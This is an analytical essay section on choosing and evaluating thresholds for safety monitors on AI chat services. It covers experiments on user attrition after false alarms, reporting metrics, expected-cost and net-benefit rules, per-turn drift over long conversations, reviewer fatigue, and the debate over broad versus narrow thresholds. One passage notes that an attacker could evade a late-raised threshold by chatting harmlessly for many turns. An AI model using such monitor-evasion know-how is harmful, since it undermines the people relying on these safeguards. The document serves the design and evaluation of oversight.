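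A silent trial can't show whether people interrupted by the new monitor would reword their question, switch models or give up. If the old monitor is still active, it also cuts some conversations short, so the new one can't score what would have come next. The new monitor may also detect a person in danger without anyone responding, so the company should send the most serious alerts to reviewers even during the trial.

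### An experiment on leaving

To learn how many users leave because of false alarms, a company would have to randomly choose which users to interrupt. The closest precedent may be OpenAI's comparison of ordinary chats with and without its safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier conversations. It found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred. But users' preferences between replies don't show whether they would stay with the service, and ordinary chats contain few interruptions.

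For the experiment, the company would choose two thresholds that its safety team considers acceptable and randomly assign each account to one. It should randomise accounts rather than conversations, because a user who loses one conversation may start another or remember the interruption a week later.

The monitor would log scores in both groups. The useful comparison is between users in the two groups whose score lands between the thresholds for the first time, since the monitor interrupts only those in the lower-threshold group. The two groups are treated the same until then.

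This makes the experiment far smaller. Suppose 80% of users normally return the next month, an interruption lowers that to 78%, and 1% of users have a score between the thresholds. Detecting the drop with 80% probability takes about 6,500 such users in each group, so the company has to enrol about 650,000 accounts per group. Comparing all accounts instead would shrink the difference to 0.02 percentage points, and the company would need about 63 million per group.

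The company should group users by the turn on which the score first landed between the thresholds, rather than by final conversation length, because the interruptions themselves can affect length. An interruption on turn 30 may end a conversation that would have lasted 100 turns. Late interruptions may well be the most harmful, but they are also the rarest. If a tenth of the affected users first score between the thresholds after turn 50, measuring the effect on them alone takes ten times as many accounts as measuring it on all affected users.

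The company should measure return rates over at least a week and a month, and also track cancelled subscriptions. To measure task completion, it could check whether code passes its tests, or have graders who don't know which group the user was in decide whether she got what she wanted. It should count a task as finished if she finishes it in a new conversation, and record the extra time.

Some people who leave will have meant harm, so reviewers should label each conversation as harmful or harmless. They should use only the text up to the flagged turn, because anything later would reveal which group the conversation was in. The main result would be the difference between groups among harmless users.

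Where a higher threshold would be too dangerous, as with biological weapons, the company can keep the threshold and randomise the response. It might switch half of the flagged users to a weaker model immediately, and ask the other half about their purpose first, switching them only if the answer isn't convincing. This would show which response drives fewer people away, but not how many would have stayed without any interruption.

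#### Withholding an intervention

Some people in the group with the higher threshold will not get a response they would have got in the other group, and a few of them may need it. Medical trials have the same problem. The usual condition for running one is equipoise, which means experts are unsure which treatment is better.

That condition rules out withholding help from someone who has described a suicide plan or deciding at random whether to call the police. It plausibly holds when the choice is whether to show a helpline banner for a borderline score, since there is little evidence on whether repeated banners help. The law may be stricter than the ethics. Where California's rule on crisis referrals applies, a company could compare two wordings of the referral but could not leave it out.

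With any threshold, people just below it already get no response, and companies move thresholds for all their users at once without a comparison group. A careful experiment near the threshold seems better, because the company would at least find out whom the change hurt. It would still need a stronger check to review the withheld alerts within minutes and step in if someone is in danger, and an independent board with the power to stop the experiment.

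Asking for consent may affect the results, because a user who knows she is in a study of false alarms may react to one differently. She can instead agree in advance to safety experiments in general, with the right to opt out, and the company can exclude minors. The possible victims of a violent user can't consent, which is a strong reason to exclude threats against other people from the study.

### What a useful report would contain

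The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already requires some of these figures. Its reporting template includes the accuracy, precision and recall (sensitivity) of automated removals and the method behind them, and the largest platforms must break the accuracy figures down by language. But as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the rules don't define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, and improve its score by rejecting more appeals.

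For a conversation monitor, the most important figure is the conversation false alarm rate at each length. With these invented figures, the overall rate is 0.65%:

| Turns in the conversation | Share of harmless conversations | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 6–50 | 9% | 2% |
| Over 50 | 1% | 20% |

One in five long conversations has a false alarm, even though the average rate looks fine. The report should also give miss rates by conversation length, since safeguards like OpenAI's can weaken in long conversations.

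Companies should report each language's false alarm rate with the number of labelled conversations it is based on. If reviewers found no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations in Finnish, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Companies rarely know which users are toxicologists, but they can report rates by subject and by type of organisation. They can also publish the share of all false alarms that falls on the most affected 1% of users, which would show how concentrated false alarms are without identifying anyone.

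Readers also need the flag rate, the precision, an estimate of sensitivity with its range of error, and how often reviewers agreed. They need to know how many alerts led to a banner, a weaker model, a refusal, a human review or a call to the police, and how many the company later reversed. The company should state whether "harmless" includes requests it blocks on purpose as a safety margin, and which version of the monitor the figures describe, since a rate from launch may be out of date within weeks.

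A company that publishes its false alarm rate should also state the rate it was aiming for and when it set that target. The EU rules don't require a target, so a platform can publish a poor figure without having missed any goal.

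## Choosing the threshold

A company that has measured its monitor's error rates still has to decide how many harmless people it will disturb to catch one more dangerous conversation. Signal detection theory has a simple formula for this, but to use it the company must first estimate how bad each kind of error is, and people can easily disagree about that by a factor of a thousand.

### The expected-cost rule

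Suppose a conversation gets the score x, and a share b of all conversations are harmful. Write p₁(x) for how common that score is among harmful conversations, and p₀(x) for how common it is among harmless ones. Staying silent is a mistake only if the conversation is harmful, so its expected cost is proportional to b × p₁(x) × the cost of a miss. Raising an alert is a mistake only if the conversation is harmless, so its expected cost is proportional to (1 − b) × p₀(x) × the cost of a false alarm. The monitor should raise an alert when silence would cost more, which is when

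p₁(x) / p₀(x) > [(1 − b) / b] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the score changes the odds of harm. The right side doesn't depend on the conversation, so it works as a threshold.

The same rule can use the probability of harm, as *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) does for cybersecurity alerts. The monitor should raise an alert when that probability is above

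cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a 1% chance of harm is enough to raise an alarm. The table applies the rule to a monitor whose scores follow bell curves, with a d′ of 3 and a base rate of 0.2%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Alert when the chance of harm exceeds | Threshold | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
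|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.57 | 28% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9% | 2.80 | 58% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.04 | 83% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.27 | 96% | 10% |

Each tenfold increase in the cost of a miss lowers the threshold by 0.77 standard deviations. When harm is rare, a tenfold drop in its base rate raises the threshold by the same amount.

The probability in the second column applies to a conversation exactly at the threshold, and most alerts score higher. In the third row, the monitor's precision is about 7%, but the least suspicious conversation it flags has only a 1% chance of being harmful. A company that looks only at precision may therefore conclude that its alerts are worthwhile when those near the threshold are not.

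The "cost of a miss" covers only how much worse a miss is than a hit. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) derives the rule with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes, and the threshold depends on the difference between the costs of a miss and a hit. If a helpline banner makes no difference to nine in ten suicidal users, the average cost of missing one is a tenth of what it would be if the banner always worked, and if the banner never helped, it wouldn't be worth showing, however severe the harm.

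The rule assumes that the company knows the base rate and how scores are distributed, that all false alarms cost the same, that all misses cost the same, and that every alert gets the same response. It also assumes that costs add up, so that three errors cost three times as much as one. Drummond and Holte's *Learning to Live with False Alarms* notes that its own analysis makes this assumption. Several of these assumptions fail when conversations are long and reviewers are overloaded.

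### Net benefit when the costs are in dispute

Doctors have a similar problem when they decide who should have a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) proposed a way to compare tests without first agreeing on how harmful each error is. It starts from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would want treatment, because that probability implies how the patient weighs a missed disease against unnecessary treatment.

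Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Her threshold is 10%, and she is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The formula is

net benefit = sensitivity × b − false alarm rate × (1 − b) × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold probability, or 1/9 for this doctor. Net benefit counts correct detections and subtracts the false alarms at that exchange rate. The strategy with the highest net benefit is best for anyone who accepts the rate.

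The company can ask how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more harmful conversation. The table shows one monitor's net benefit at five thresholds, per 100,000 conversations, 200 of them harmful.

| Threshold | Caught | False alarms | A catch is worth 1 false alarm | Worth 10 | Worth 100 | Worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 168 | 2,270 | −2,102 | −59 | **146** | **166** |
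| 2.5 | 138 | 620 | −481 | 76 | 132 | 138 |
| 3 | 100 | 135 | −35 | **87** | 99 | 100 |
| 3.5 | 62 | 23 | **38** | 59 | 61 | 62 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 29 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Alert on everything | 200 | 99,800 | −99,600 | −9,780 | −798 | 100 |

At an exchange rate of 10, the lowest threshold is worse than having no monitor, because its net benefit is negative and never raising an alert has a net benefit of zero.

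The table also shows which disagreements about the value of a catch affect the choice of threshold. A threshold of 2 is better than 2.5 whenever a catch is worth more than about 55 false alarms. Two managers who value a catch at 100 and 1,000 false alarms would therefore both choose 2 from this list, though they would disagree if lower thresholds were available. Managers who value it at 10 and 100 would choose different thresholds, so they have to settle their disagreement.

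A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of exchange rates. It can't show which rate is right, and *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* treats that choice as subjective. The method also needs scores that are accurate as probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten wouldn't change the area under the ROC curve, but a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

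Applying net benefit to monitors raises an ethical problem that is much smaller in medicine. A patient who risks an unnecessary biopsy is also the person who might have cancer, so he can reasonably choose his own exchange rate between the two harms. When a monitor meant to stop poisoners blocks a toxicologist, she is harmed by the false alarm, while the monitor's protection goes to other people. Neither her preferences nor theirs are enough on their own to set the exchange rate.

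### One threshold over fifty turns

Suppose every conversation has 50 turns, 0.2% of conversations contain one harmful turn, and a miss is 100 times as bad as interrupting a harmless conversation. An engineer who treats each conversation as a single message will set the threshold at 2.04, as in the first table. If false alarms are independent from turn to turn, the monitor will interrupt 65% of harmless conversations.

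The engineer has to use the conversation false alarm rate to find the best threshold. The table gives costs per 100,000 conversations, with one false alarm as the unit. It counts a catch only if the monitor flags the harmful turn itself.

| Threshold | Harmless conversations interrupted | Harmful conversations missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04 | 65,100 | 33 of 200 | 68,400 |
| 3.33 | 2,100 | 126 of 200 | 14,700 |
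| No monitor | 0 | 200 of 200 | 20,000 |

Over 50 turns, the threshold that was best for one message costs more than three times as much as having no monitor. The best threshold for 50 turns is 1.3 standard deviations higher, and it misses most of the harm. This is because the monitor has 50 chances to raise a false alarm and only one to catch harm. The result would be better if the harm lasted several turns or if the test combined evidence across turns.

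Gao sets out two versions of this problem for AI agents. A company can put a value on detections and a cost on false alarms, then maximise the value minus the cost. Or it can set a false alarm budget and catch as much as possible within it. Gao uses a budget because the experiments didn't measure real costs.

Choosing a false alarm budget still implies an exchange rate between catches and interrupted conversations. For the same monitor, a 5% budget over 100 turns makes sense only if one catch is worth about 225 interrupted conversations. If the base rate were one in 100,000 instead of 0.2%, a catch would have to be worth about 45,000. A company that sets a 5% budget for every kind of harm is therefore using very different exchange rates, probably without having chosen any of them.

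#### Costs that change with time

The cost of an interruption also depends on when it happens. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) models alarms about business processes that are still running. Its cost model includes the cost of intervening, the cost of compensating someone for an unnecessary intervention, and how much of the harm an intervention can still prevent. Each can change as the process continues.

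Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues give the example of the Dutch unemployment agency UWV, which sometimes keeps paying people who have found work. An early investigation can stop the payments, but the agency can't always recover money it has already paid. Using records of real cases, they found that changing the threshold as a case progressed lowered the net cost, and that delaying an alarm instead of raising it as soon as the predicted risk passed the threshold also lowered it.

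In the earlier example, a user who had to start over after a block lost 5 minutes at turn 10 and 45 minutes at turn 90. If nothing else changed, that ninefold difference would justify a threshold 0.73 standard deviations higher at turn 90 than at turn 10.

Raising the threshold late in a conversation would be risky for weapons monitors, because an attacker could chat harmlessly for 90 turns and then ask the dangerous question. Making late interruptions less disruptive, for example by letting users carry their files and decisions into a new conversation, would reduce the need for a higher threshold without helping attackers.

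#### Harm before the alert

A late alert is partly a miss, and how much it still helps depends on the type of harm. If a model has already given a user the recipe for a nerve agent, an alert one reply later may prevent almost no harm. A delusional spiral does more damage with every turn, so stopping it on turn 40 is still much better than stopping it on turn 400.

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied this trade-off with a loss that *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives as

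chance of a false alarm + λ × average delay.

Here λ is the cost of one more turn of undetected harm, measured in false alarms. If harm is equally likely to begin on any turn that follows a harmless one, the best possible rule is to raise an alert when the probability that harm has begun passes a fixed level. After each turn, the monitor updates the odds:

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio of the latest score,

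where ρ is the chance that harm begins on a given turn. Adding ρ keeps the odds from sinking towards zero during a long harmless stretch, much as CUSUM's lower limit does.

The earlier monitor gives high scores on 40% of harmful turns and 10% of harmless ones. Raising the probability required for an alert from 10% to 50% would make its alerts much more reliable, but it would add about seven turns of undetected harm on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on λ.

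Small changes take far longer to detect. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee's *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), the average score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, and Shiryaev's method takes about 500 observations after the rise to detect it. A companion-app user with 950 turns a month would take about two weeks to reach that number.

Delay can matter even within one reply. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens a language model produces between the start of a false statement and the alert. At the same false alarm rate, a detector based on CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens, while a simpler one that scored each token took 31. The theoretical minimum at a 1% false alarm rate was about 1.3 tokens. The detectors' delays cover only the false statements they caught, so a company would have to count missed ones separately.

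### When staff ignore some alerts

So far, we have treated an alert as equivalent to a response. If a person has to act on the alert, the best threshold for the monitor alone may not be the best one for the monitor and the person together. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed this in *Systems with Human Monitors*, using a signal detection model in which an automated alarm and a human operator each receive noisy information about the same situation. They found that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload, rather than to give the alarm its own best error rates, as they usually did.

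The effect can be large. The next table is for the monitor with a d′ of 3, a base rate of 0.2%, and one check per conversation. The last four columns give the share of all harmful conversations that staff act on, each under a different assumption about how staff respond.

| Threshold | Precision | They act on every alert | Response rate equals precision | Response rate is the square root of precision | Half act on everything, half match precision |
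|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | **84%** | 6% | 22% | **45%** |
| 2.5 | 18% | 69% | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 50% | 21% | **33%** | 36% |
| 3.5 | 73% | 31% | **22%** | 26% | 27% |
| 4 | 91% | 16% | 14% | 15% | 15% |

If staff act on every alert, the lowest threshold catches the most harm. If the share of alerts they act on matches the monitor's precision, as most people's responses did in the laboratory experiments on probability matching, a threshold of 3.5 is best and 3 is nearly as good. Lowering the threshold from 3.5 to 2 would then nearly triple the number of harmful conversations the monitor flags but cut the number staff act on by about three quarters.

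The assumption of probability matching is probably too pessimistic for reviewers who can read the conversation before deciding. The square-root rule assumes a smaller drop in responses. At 7% precision, staff respond to 26% of alerts instead of 7%, and the best threshold falls to 3. In the last column, half the staff follow their instructions and open every alert, and the lowest threshold is best again. The case for a higher threshold therefore depends on how far reviewers' response rate falls when precision is very low.

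The response may be weaker than full matching. In signal detection experiments, people typically move their own thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, according to *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues. But this is evidence about how people weigh costs and probabilities, not about how reviewers behave after months of false alerts.

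A company could directly measure how reviewers respond to a change in threshold. At each of two thresholds, it could add test conversations with known answers to the review queue and count how many of them reviewers act on. The test conversations would have to be hard to distinguish from real ones, and few enough not to raise the queue's precision much.

When reviewers have a fixed amount of time, lowering the threshold can make them miss more harmful conversations. At a threshold of 3, the monitor raises about 235 alerts per 100,000 conversations, and reviewers who read them all find 50% of the harmful conversations. If the company lowers the threshold to 2 and reviewers can still read only that many alerts, they will find just 8% by reading at random, but still 50% by starting with the highest scores. Sorting alerts by score therefore removes much of the risk of missing true alerts among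 the false ones, as long as reviewers read their full share.

#### Who should set it

Botzer and colleagues also tested how well people choose an alarm threshold. In one experiment, 72 engineering students set the threshold for a device that flagged faulty products. All of them knew how common faults were and what each outcome would earn or cost. Some also learned the device's sensitivity and false alarm rate, and others learned how likely a product was to be faulty if it was flagged (the precision) and if it wasn't. No group chose the best settings, but this last group came closest. The paper also describes an earlier study in which people moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

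*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* adds that people react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they need. Both problems apply to reviewers, who see every false alarm and almost none of the misses. Their complaints are useful evidence of the burden of false alarms, but a company that adjusted its threshold only in response to complaints would probably set it too high.

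### A block, a crisis message and a police referral

The next table applies the expected-cost rule to three responses. Each kind of harm has its own monitor with a d′ of 3. The 0.15% base rate is the OpenAI estimate used earlier. The other base rates and all the exchange rates are invented.

| Response | Base rate | False responses that one correct one is worth | Act when the chance of harm exceeds | Threshold | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases caught |
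|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis message | 0.15% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.36 | 8.6% | 95% |
| Block for catastrophic misuse | 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 0.0001% | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% |
| Police referral for planned violence | 1 in a million | 10 | 9% | 5.34 | 1 in 21 million | 1% |

One threshold can't serve all three, even with a perfectly calibrated score. In this example, a 2% chance that a conversation ends in violence or suicide is twenty times the level that justifies a crisis message, but less than a quarter of the level that a police referral requires. A company that used the referral threshold for both would withhold the crisis message from nearly everyone who needed it. If it used the message threshold for both, it would send police to the homes of huge numbers of harmless people.

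The threshold for the crisis message is the easiest to choose, because it changes little when the assumptions change. If repeated messages halved the usefulness of each correct message, the threshold would rise only to about 1.6, and 5.5% of harmless users would still see a message.

The best threshold for the automatic block depends heavily on how many false blocks it is worth accepting to stop one real attempt, which nobody knows. If the number is 100 million instead of one million, the threshold falls to 0.73 and the monitor blocks 23% of all harmless conversations. Few companies would accept that, but they can reduce the damage by running the monitor only where the harm could occur. If 1% of conversations concern biology and all the dangerous ones are among them, the base rate within biology is 100 times as high. The best threshold there is then 0.73 even at the original one million false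 blocks per attempt stopped. The monitor catches 99% of attempts and blocks 23% of harmless biology conversations, or 0.23% of all conversations.

This is roughly how a broad biology safeguard looks from outside. Its average cost is tiny, but biologists bear almost all of it. The expected-cost rule permits this because it adds up costs regardless of who bears them. Gao mentions limiting the false alarm rate in the worst-affected group as an alternative.

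For police referrals, the rule mainly shows that a score alone isn't good enough. Among 800 million users, a threshold of 5.34 would flag about 8 of the 800 who are planning violence, along with 38 harmless people. Checking such a low false alarm rate would require labelling tens of millions of harmless cases. These figures also assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is unlikely that far from the average.

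The company therefore needs a lower threshold for sending cases to reviewers and a much higher standard for calling the police. If finding one real case is worth 100,000 unnecessary five-minute reviews, or about four years of one person's work, the review threshold is 2.27. It would catch 77% of the dangerous users but also send 9.3 million harmless ones to review every week, enough work for about 19,000 full-time reviewers. Other automated checks would have to clear most of these cases first. Reviewers could then look for evidence the score doesn't include, such as a named victim or a purchased weapon.

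### The argument over broad and narrow thresholds

Supporters of broad thresholds argue that a missed threat can do far more harm than a false block. A user who is wrongly blocked loses an hour or a day, and the company can apologise, refund her and correct the classifier, but it can't undo a pandemic. If one miss could kill a million people, even a small chance of preventing it outweighs a very large number of lost hours. Drummond and Holte similarly conclude that when harmful events are rare, a large number of false alarms "must be tolerated", even if users dislike them.

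Their argument also explains why a compromise may achieve little. They measure a detector by how much it lowers total cost compared with always alerting or never alerting, whichever costs less. For the monitor with a d′ of 3 and a base rate of 0.2%, the reduction is about 73% if a miss costs as much as 100 false alarms, but only about 20% if the two errors cost the same. With equal costs and a base rate of one in 100,000, it is about 0.5%. A monitor for rare harm is hardly worth running unless misses are very costly, in which case the threshold should be low.

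False alarms are also easier to correct than misses. Users complain about visible blocks, so the company learns where its classifier goes wrong, while a successful attacker doesn't report the miss and may use the same method again. This favours starting with a broad classifier and narrowing it later, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards to avoid delaying a model.

People who favor narrow thresholds accept that misses can be terrible, but question how many of them a broad threshold prevents. An attacker blocked by one chatbot can try another, including open-weight models that run without any monitor. If half of blocked attackers get equally good help elsewhere, blocking prevents half as much harm as it seems to. False alarms can also drive away harmless users, some of whom may later be in danger. Suppose a broad threshold catches 95% of the users in crisis who stay, and a narrow one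 catches 84%. The broad one helps fewer people if it drives away more than about 12% of the users who would later be in crisis. The actual share is unknown.

Broad thresholds can also backfire when people have to respond to the alerts, because frequent false alarms can lead them to ignore real ones. In the staff example, a monitor that flagged 84% of harmful conversations led to action on only 6% of them if reviewers acted on the same share of alerts as the share that were correct. This is a strong objection to broad thresholds for review queues and police referrals, but a weak one for automatic blocks, which work equally well however many alerts came before.

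Much of the disagreement is therefore about quantities, some of which affect the threshold far more than others. With a d′ of 3, a tenfold disagreement about the base rate or the harm from a miss moves the best threshold by 0.77 standard deviations. Two experts who differ by a factor of 10,000 on the expected damage from one missed biological weapons request will want thresholds 3.1 standard deviations apart. If half of blocked attackers go elsewhere, the best threshold rises by only 0.23 standard deviations. Displacement becomes a major consideration only if nearly all attackers can go elsewhere, since 99% displacement would raise the threshold by 1.5 standard deviations.

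For catastrophic misuse, the two sides should focus on how much a model's answer adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere, and on how likely a successful answer is to lead to real harm. The harms are better understood for crisis messages and referrals, so measuring how many users leave and how staff respond to alerts of different precision would help more there.

A better detector would help both supporters and critics of broad thresholds. In the example of the block for catastrophic misuse, raising d′ from 3 to 4 would increase the share of attempts caught from 77% to 92% and cut false blocks from 1.2% to 0.5% of harmless conversations. Supporters could then agree to fewer blocks, and critics could more easily accept those that remained. How long a broad threshold should stay in place depends partly on how soon the company can build a better detector.
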